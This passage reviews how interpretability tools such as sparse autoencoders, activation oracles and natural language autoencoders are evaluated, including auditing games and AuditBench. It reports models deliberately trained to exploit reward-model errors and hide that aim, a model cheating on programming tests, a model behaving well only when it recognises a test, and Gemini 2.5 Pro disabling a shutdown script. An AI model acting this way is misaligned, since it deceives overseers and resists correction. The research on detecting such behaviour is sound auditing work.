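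This loss does not measure whether the dictionary's items match the network's real features. In the colour example, a layer that stores red and green together at full strength holds the vector (1/2, √3/2), which has length 1. A dictionary with the true colours needs two items to rebuild this vector, at a penalty of 2λ. An extra "yellow" item pointing along the vector rebuilds it equally well at a penalty of λ. If red and green often occur together, training will favour the yellow item, even though the layer was built from only three colours.

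### The usual scores

The most common score for reconstruction is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the eight tests of SAEBench, the standard benchmark:

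| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Does the language model still predict text well when it runs on the reconstructed activations? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe an item well enough to predict when it is active? |
| Sparse probing | Can one item, or a few, identify a concept chosen in advance? |
| Absorption | Do other items take over part of a concept from its main item? |
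| Spurious correlation removal | Does ablating a few items stop a classifier from using a misleading cue? |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does ablating one class's items leave other classes alone? |
| RAVEL | Can an edit change one attribute of a thing and preserve the rest? |
| Unlearning | Does suppressing some items remove knowledge of one subject and spare the rest? |

For example, a RAVEL test might take the activation for "Paris" and give some of its dictionary items the values they have for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages the success rate for the targeted attribute and the preservation rate for the others, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5.

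### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. To match the data, they gave each autoencoder 3,200 dictionary items and set it to use about 20 at once. They then compared each true feature with the closest dictionary item.

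When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match in BatchTopK's dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7–9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in feature recovery.

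Almost all the features that the autoencoders recovered were common. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Missing the rest therefore adds little reconstruction error, but missing them could matter a great deal to an auditor, who may be looking for something that a model rarely does.

The features in this test were independent of one another, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK was again the best of the four. It did not keep this advantage in their next experiment, which used real activations, so its results on the two earlier tests don't make it a safe choice for language models.

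### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with three null models. In the first, the dictionary directions stay frozen at random values and only the encoder learns. In the second, the encoder weights stay random, which largely fixes what activates each dictionary item. In the third, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

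On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 dictionary items, the best baseline on each test came close to the fully trained autoencoder. The scores were 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with a single item, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL editing. The table gives more detail for BatchTopK:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
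| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result is the most damaging. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test, so an autoencoder with random directions achieved 87% of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that much of this is due to the number of features, because among tens of thousands, some will track almost any concept by chance.

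The editing result is less damaging to trained autoencoders than it looks. If doing nothing scores about 0.5, random directions achieved only about a quarter of the trained autoencoder's improvement. The baseline that matched the trained autoencoder let its directions move, and requiring a similarity of 0.8 to their random starts still leaves room for learning. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so the test could hardly separate good dictionaries from bad ones there.

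Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training therefore helps, but a high score is weak evidence of that unless the evaluator also reports the baselines' scores. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, with several random seeds, and comparing the design with them separately on each test.

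Heap, Lawson and colleagues used a different control in 2025. They trained the autoencoder as usual but randomised the language model, and still found apparently interpretable features. A random transformer gives each word its own vector, as BERT did in the dead-salmon experiment, so an autoencoder can find features for particular words in it. Those features may be real patterns in the activations without reflecting anything the model learned. An evaluator needs both controls because they test different things.

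### Whether separate runs find the same features

If a dictionary lists the network's own features, a second autoencoder should learn roughly the same ones. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and compared each one with a reference trained on 500 million. An algorithm paired the items in the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. An item counted as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and both similarities exceeded 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

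| Training data | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

By 25 to 50 million vectors, reconstruction was close to the reference, but fewer than half the features were shared. Having the same partner also means little on its own. For example, in one weakly aligned pair, the feature from the small run responded to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting.

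Even these figures may make the method look better than it is. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matching items have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that most dictionary directions stay fairly close to their starting values early in training, when most of the improvement in reconstruction happens. Some of the agreement could therefore come from a shared start rather than from the language model. Runs with different seeds avoid this problem.

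Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reasonably reply that individual features may vary while the dictionary as a whole captures something stable. Ghosh and colleagues cite two studies in support. Lan and colleagues found that features span similar spaces even in different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and fall within small subspaces that do recur. On this view, two runs find the same subspace but divide it into different features.

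Korznikov and colleagues tested a version of this reply by giving the probe the five best items for each concept instead of one. The gap between the trained autoencoders and the best baseline was still only 3–8%. They add that the main uses of sparse autoencoders depend on single items, because researchers label, amplify and remove them one at a time. Someone who only needs a subspace can accept the reply, but a researcher who reports that "item 411 represents medical research" needs to show that the item returns in another run. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict against the technique.

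### Scoring a description by its predictions

A dictionary item or neuron still needs a label. Large dictionaries contain millions of items, too many for people to read, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline in which language models write and score the labels. The usual test checks whether a label predicts when the item activates. Korznikov and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that strongly activated an item and asked for a short description. Another copy of the model read only the description and judged which of 100 new passages would activate the item. Half of the new passages activated it, at various strengths, and half were random passages that did not. The score is the share of correct judgements. In a stricter version, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced for neurons in *Language models can explain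 neurons in language models* (2023), the model predicts the activation at every token.

The half-and-half design makes high scores easier to get. Suppose an item is active in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and its description correctly classifies 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones, for a test score of 90%. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 active ones but wrongly flag 9,990 others, so fewer than 1% of the flagged passages would activate the item. Random passages are also easy to reject. The description "legal language" would score well for an item that responds only to the word "plaintiff", because few random passages are about law. Including legal passages without that word would show that the description is too broad.

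These scores also fail several sanity checks. They hardly fell when Korznikov and colleagues kept the dictionary directions near random values, and even with a random encoder, about 30% of items scored above 0.7. They don't reliably improve with training either. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on a small fraction of the data often scored higher than the reference. Choosing training vectors that were as different from each other as possible, which favours unusually long ones, raised the interpretability score in 79% of comparisons with random selection but generally worsened reconstruction. A good score shows that the description fits the item reasonably well, but it isn't evidence that the language model uses the item.

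### Systems that turn activations into text

Lenses, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders skip the dictionary and translate an activation directly.

A lens does this with fixed arithmetic. The logit lens treats a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix that estimates how changes at that layer affect the last one:

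token scores = U × J × h, where J = average of ∂h(last layer)/∂h

Here h is the activation and U is the model's table for turning the last layer into token scores. Some positions in a text have very noisy gradients, which can distort the average. The R-lens, a 2026 variant, replaces the ordinary gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another variant, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate J for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also uses layer-wise relevance propagation and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the other two lenses, though they call this result preliminary.

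Activation oracles are more flexible because they answer questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which fine-tunes a copy of the model under study to accept activations as part of its prompt. The training tasks are answering questions about the activations, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the text before or after the point where the activations came from.

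A natural language autoencoder does not take a question as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewarding its verbaliser for accurate reconstruction fails when training starts this way, because the verbaliser writes nonsense. They therefore first train it on summaries that Claude wrote of the text up to each point. After this stage, the autoencoder typically explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations, rising to 60–80% after full training.

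### What the reconstruction score rewards

The verbaliser thus starts out summarising text, and it can score well by continuing to do so. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without a description, and it explained 64% of the variance. A verbaliser that received activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 80%, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

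The raw score also needs a chance level, because activations from unrelated texts often resemble each other. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures this by comparing each reconstruction with the wrong activations, then rescales the similarity:

adjusted score = (similarity − chance) / (1 − chance)

If the similarity is 0.85 and mismatched pairs average 0.70, the adjusted score is only 0.5.

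A good reconstruction doesn't rule out other descriptions, either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training compares the reconstruction with one activation, not a set of candidates, so an explanation doesn't have to exclude rival accounts. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. Two descriptions can fit quite different ranges of activations that have the same average, and a reconstructor that outputs a single best guess then can't reward the better description. The paper's reconstructor models the whole range of activations that fit a description. On three model families, this slowed the growth of false statements during training and kept the gains in usefulness.

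Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions causally. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming line. The verbaliser's description of the activation at the end of the given line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description (and "habit" to "house"), ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The new line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

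This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because the same edit might have steered the model towards a mouse whatever it had been planning. A person might also well have guessed "rabbit" from the line about the carrot alone.

### Whether the reader could have guessed

That objection applies to every system that uses a language model to describe activations, and researchers can test it by giving a similar reader the prompt without the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, did this for two earlier methods. LIT, a close relative of activation oracles, fine-tunes a model to answer questions about a layer's activations. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into an ordinary model's prompt without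 any training. The questions came from earlier evaluations and concerned facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question:

| What the reader receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from a whole layer (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

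The activations gave no advantage on average. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the original text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the recovered text. That copy did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of question. LIT could therefore have succeeded by reconstructing the prompt and answering from general knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers taught the target model facts about invented people. When each person's country and tastes fitted stereotypes about the name, LIT's answers gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the names, this fell to 3%. With invented names and invented answers, accuracy was zero. They then taught such facts only to the reader. If the reader's answers had come from the target model, accuracy should have been zero, but it ranged from 12%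 to 45% depending on the question.

The reversed experiment is strong evidence that readers insert their own knowledge, even though each question had at most ten possible answers, so some hits must be luck. The failure on invented people is harder to interpret because the facts may not have been easy for any method to read. In a similar experiment, a linear probe on the target's activations got only 18–38% right.

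*Activation Oracles* (2025) tested its oracles on seven new classification datasets, including ones for identifying the topic of a news story and the language of a text. Success on these datasets shows that an oracle can handle unfamiliar questions, but anyone with the text could answer them too.

Bazzani and Mossing asked about the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, because a model can't answer these questions well from the text, although its activations might hold the answer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. This is better evidence for natural language autoencoders than any test on general facts. However, the verbaliser had trained on descriptions that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from the text, so it might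 have learned from Sonnet what to pick out about an author. A fairer comparison would have been a copy of Qwen with the same training but only the text to read. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with the descriptions, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might gain nothing from them.

### Predicting what a change to the prompt would do

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding comparison so far, on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected odd responses to a large set of mostly real user prompts and had an AI agent investigate each response by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

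Each investigation produced claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible, since the investigator had thought them worth testing. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

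None of the three tools helped the predictor make better predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The tools' output changed the predictor's answers, but the improvements were offset by cases where the output misled it or left out what mattered. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The causal link was explicit in the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for only 0.6% of the true claims.

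The design can only test causes that are in the prompt, which gives one advantage to a predictor that relies on text. The predictor also couldn't edit the prompt or the activations, so the results don't apply to steering or patching. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could do. Karvonen and colleagues see the result mainly as a warning about harder cases that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

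They also re-examined four published case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used descriptions to work out why Claude behaved strangely. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from an account of the behaviour alone. The descriptions may have saved the investigators time, but these cases don't show that the descriptions revealed anything that couldn't have been guessed without them.

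### Tests that the text can't answer

The results are better when the answer is nowhere in the text, as with the three secret-word models that read identical text. Bazzani and Mossing also tested this by adding a vector for one of 58 concepts to Qwen's activations while it read unrelated documents. They then checked whether the description mentioned the concept, which a reader could not infer from the text alone. The standard verbaliser could detect such concepts, but less reliably from layer 24, where it had trained, than from layers closer to where they added the vector.

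A lens has an advantage here because a fixed matrix can't reason about the prompt. If a lens produces "Simba" from a riddle that never mentions the name, the activation must have pointed towards it. But only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information.

Success on planted secrets may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues note that a secret word is foreign to the conversation, so an auditor can look for the odd item. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually one of many unremarkable things in the prompt. Szablewski and colleagues found that the way a secret is planted also matters for oracles and lenses. They tried sparse autoencoders too, but left them out of the main results because they found too little valid signal.

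Bauer and colleagues built a set of tests for oracles designed to avoid both problems. They also made new training data by having a language model split a chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but might be answerable from the activations for that part. Replacing the older question set with this one raised the oracle's score from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. With all their other changes, the score reached 0.44.

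Their work also shows how easily an evaluator can underrate an oracle. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But its relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 83% of the time. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. Only the second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it answered from the full text.

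An oracle's answer doesn't show whether it is fabricated, but repeated sampling helps. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but the filter kept only 19% of cases and discarded roughly three in five correct answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate confidence on the same kind of task, with four oracles. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 samples worked best. If the auditor could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one directly worked better. Agreement is less useful when the prompt suggests an answer, because an oracle can give the same wrong answer every time.

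## Testing whether an interpretation helps with real work

An interpretation is useful if people who have it do a task better than people who don't. To test this, an evaluator chooses a task that matters, such as finding a behaviour that a language model conceals. One group gets the interpretation, another gets the best alternative, and the evaluator compares how often each succeeds. Karvonen and colleagues ran an experiment of this form, in which Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of editing a prompt.

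How useful an interpretation method appears depends on what it is compared with. Suppose auditors find a hidden behaviour 30% of the time by chatting with the model, 60% of the time with a sparse autoencoder, and 60% of the time with a keyword search of the training data. The autoencoder doubles the success rate of chatting, but does no better than the keyword search, which takes almost no effort to run. An evaluator who compared the autoencoder only with chatting would recommend the wrong tool. The groups of auditors using each method also need similar skill, time and access to the model, because a difference in any of these could produce the same gap in success rates.

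### Simple methods as competitors

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2025, tested whether autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. It compared an ordinary linear probe with probes that could use only a limited number of autoencoder features. The team had expected a probe built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar prompts better, because it would have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

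The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on prompts unlike those it had trained on. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on similar new prompts, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives the team's later view that autoencoders are good for finding things nobody was looking for. A researcher who already knows what to look for does better by collecting labelled examples of it.

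*AxBench* (2025) compares methods on two jobs: detecting a concept in a text, and steering a model to work the concept into its answers. The models are Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For steering, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), follows the user's instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The score is the harmonic mean:

steering score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

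If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer that mentions the concept fluently but ignores the user's question therefore scores 0, even though the ordinary average of its ratings would be 1.33.

Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, scored about 0.62, and sparse autoencoders scored about 0.17. On detection, where chance is 0.5, autoencoders scored about 0.70 and a simple direction scored 0.94. That direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

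Part of this gap came from how the benchmark chose autoencoder features. It relied on automatic labels, so a feature with a wrong label counted against the autoencoder. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and label the features, the autoencoder's steering performance came close to LoRA's. This corrects the labelling problem but gives up one of the main attractions of autoencoders, that they need no labelled examples. Even if autoencoders matched LoRA, they would still steer less well than a well-written prompt.

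Interpretability is more likely to help where simpler methods have failed. Nanda and colleagues describe an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour with its usual tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. However, sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering vector.

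### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, organised a blind game for human auditors. They planted an objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku that concerned reward models, which imitate human ratings to score a language model's answers during training. They first trained Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. They then trained it not to admit this aim.

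Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. They had to explain its odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. A correct report had to identify over 90% of the errors the model exploited. The table gives the total hours each team worked before discovering that the model had learned about these fictional errors.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours |
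|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no autoencoders | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Over 70, without success |

The organisers had planned only one team with access to autoencoders. On the first morning, one member solved the puzzle in 90 minutes, before most colleagues were awake, and the organisers then split the team in two. Team 1's time is therefore one researcher's time, which makes it weaker evidence for autoencoders than it looks. Team 2 had the same tools and took three times as many hours as Team 3, which had no autoencoders.

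Team 4's failure is also weak evidence about interpretability. Team 3 had the model's weights but never used them, so its advantage over Team 4 probably came mostly from access to the training data. The teams also differed in size and background, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic.

The researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI "that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which autoencoder features became active. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. One of the invented documents ranked 20th, although only 1 in 10,000 documents in the collection was invented. The search used a small, separate model and had no access to the one under audit. The autoencoder might therefore have found the documents because they were about AI behaviour, without revealing anything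 hidden in the model.

Autoencoders did better than search in other cases. When the researchers searched with an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate, the search usually failed, but a feature for reward-model errors was often active. In ordinary chats, 83 features were active more than 90% of the time at the marker that opens the model's turn, and two of them concerned reward-model errors. But the researchers already knew the answer by this stage, and they had thought to inspect the marker only after noticing a relevant feature there. Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can help with audits in principle, but that more blind games are needed to show that it does in practice.

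Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since used AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with a natural language autoencoder did better than the baselines, and could succeed without the training data that the winning human teams had relied on. This is encouraging for outside auditors who can inspect a model's activations but not its training data.

### AuditBench

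Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one per copy, including flattery, hostility to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess in two different ways, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

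The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

Three of the tools needed no access to activations. They made the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with words the investigator chose. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which a second language model generated many varied prompts and returned all the results.

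| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chosen opening words, assisted | 51.6% |
| User's next message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Raw text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Test conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Each rate comes from 56 × 16 = 896 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin on a difference between two tools would be about 4.4 points. The actual margin is wider because runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. The three assisted tools are far outside that range.

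Tools that used activations helped only with the easiest group of models, those trained on documents with the milder training against confession. On these models, the investigator succeeded 40.2% of the time without an additional tool and 46.9% of the time, on average, with one of the five activation tools. Honesty steering did 11 percentage points worse than no tool, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and a different steering vector were the strongest. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group. With assisted raw text, the investigator succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group, probably because continuing a document suits a model that learned its behaviour from documents.

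The stronger training against confession also penalised examples of confessing. On models trained this way, the activation tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse on average than using no tool. When the models had also learned their behaviour from conversations, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer who tested a new tool only on the easiest group of models might well overrate it.

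Allowing ten guesses makes the scoring generous, and any auditor would suspect some of the behaviours, such as flattery. An evaluator could measure how much this helps the investigator by running it on the original Llama model and counting how often its guesses still match a behaviour on the list.

### Why good tools may not help an investigator

*Activation Oracles* reports excellent results on auditing tasks that score the oracle's own answers. In AuditBench, however, investigators did better with an oracle than without one on only 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of shortfall the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

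The investigator may not use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted raw text, the investigator never tried it. When the investigator could choose the model's opening words, it often chose words the model was likely to write anyway.

A noisy tool can also replace better work. Investigators with Petri's conversations asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as those without them. They found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 instead of 60. With honesty steering, the models often generated false confessions to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these leads.

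Finally, an investigator may see relevant evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. The investigator did better with the model that was hostile to AI regulation. Features about regulation and criticism of government led it to the right answer in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. Other tools led to the right answer more often, with 14 successes for activation oracles and 15 each for two of the assisted tools.

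A stronger investigator might use the same tools better, but it would probably also find more by chatting alone, so the benefit of a tool may not grow with the investigator's ability. Evaluators should report both how well a tool scores alone and how much it helps the investigator, because a tool that scores poorly alone needs different repairs from one that scores well but doesn't help.

### People as judges

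Many explanations are meant for people, and researchers can test these directly by measuring whether they help someone predict what a model will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had users study a model's answers, with or without explanations, and then predict its answers to new inputs. No explanations accompanied the new inputs, since they could have given the answers away. Users also predicted how a change to an input would affect the model's answer. Few of the five methods clearly helped, and users' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones did.

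People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices using a simple formula. People who saw a formula with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the formula's workings were worse at correcting its large errors, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues found a similar problem with feature attribution. Users asked to decide whether an image classifier was defective relied mainly on its predictions and could not spot defects from the attribution maps.

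The most striking success comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They looked for concepts, represented as directions in its activations, that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that were rare in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new puzzles.

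This is a demanding test because the concepts had to teach experts something about a subject they already knew well. But the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from seeing a strong program's moves. Four players are also too few to measure the size of the improvement. A fair comparison would give two groups equally difficult puzzles and the same amount of AlphaZero's analysis, but choose the examples by concept for only one group.

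Satisfaction ratings are much easier to collect than results like these, but they depend on who gives them. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan et al., 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups put unwarranted trust in explanations that contained numbers, but to different degrees and for different reasons. People with an AI background tended to assume they could use the numbers for diagnosis, while others took them as a sign of intelligence. The average rating can therefore change with the mix of participants even if the explanation stays the same. Ratings can show whether people will want to use an explanation, but testing whether it helps them requires measuring their performance on a task.

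### Near-term use or full understanding

Results like these have changed what the main laboratories work on. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal on future ones. In 2024 it had spent much of its time reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues say they learned little from this, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

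They also recommend trying the simplest method first. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

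Anthropic made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One of Lindsey's reasons also suggests that AuditBench's ranking of tools may change with newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The best tools in AuditBench work by getting a model to write something revealing. If newer models reveal less in writing, those tools will get worse, and activation tools could overtake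 them without having improved, so evaluators will need to repeat these comparisons on new models.

Critics of the practical approach object that a method can succeed on a proxy task without providing understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has extra overhead that the simpler methods it competes with don't have. The research that survives is then whatever beats those methods, whether or not it explains anything. For example, one of Team 3's two routes to the hidden documents in the auditing game taught the team nothing about how the model it was auditing worked. Someone noticed an invented person, Carlos Mendoza, in a training sample and searched for the name. The search worked because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same names.

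Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can test understanding if researchers use their explanation to make a prediction that could turn out false. This answers part of the objection, but someone still has to think of the prediction, and the case for full reverse-engineering is that it could find failures nobody thinks to test for. They themselves give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly plans to lie. Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives more carefully. A complete account of the model's mechanisms would, in principle, reveal both kinds of deception.

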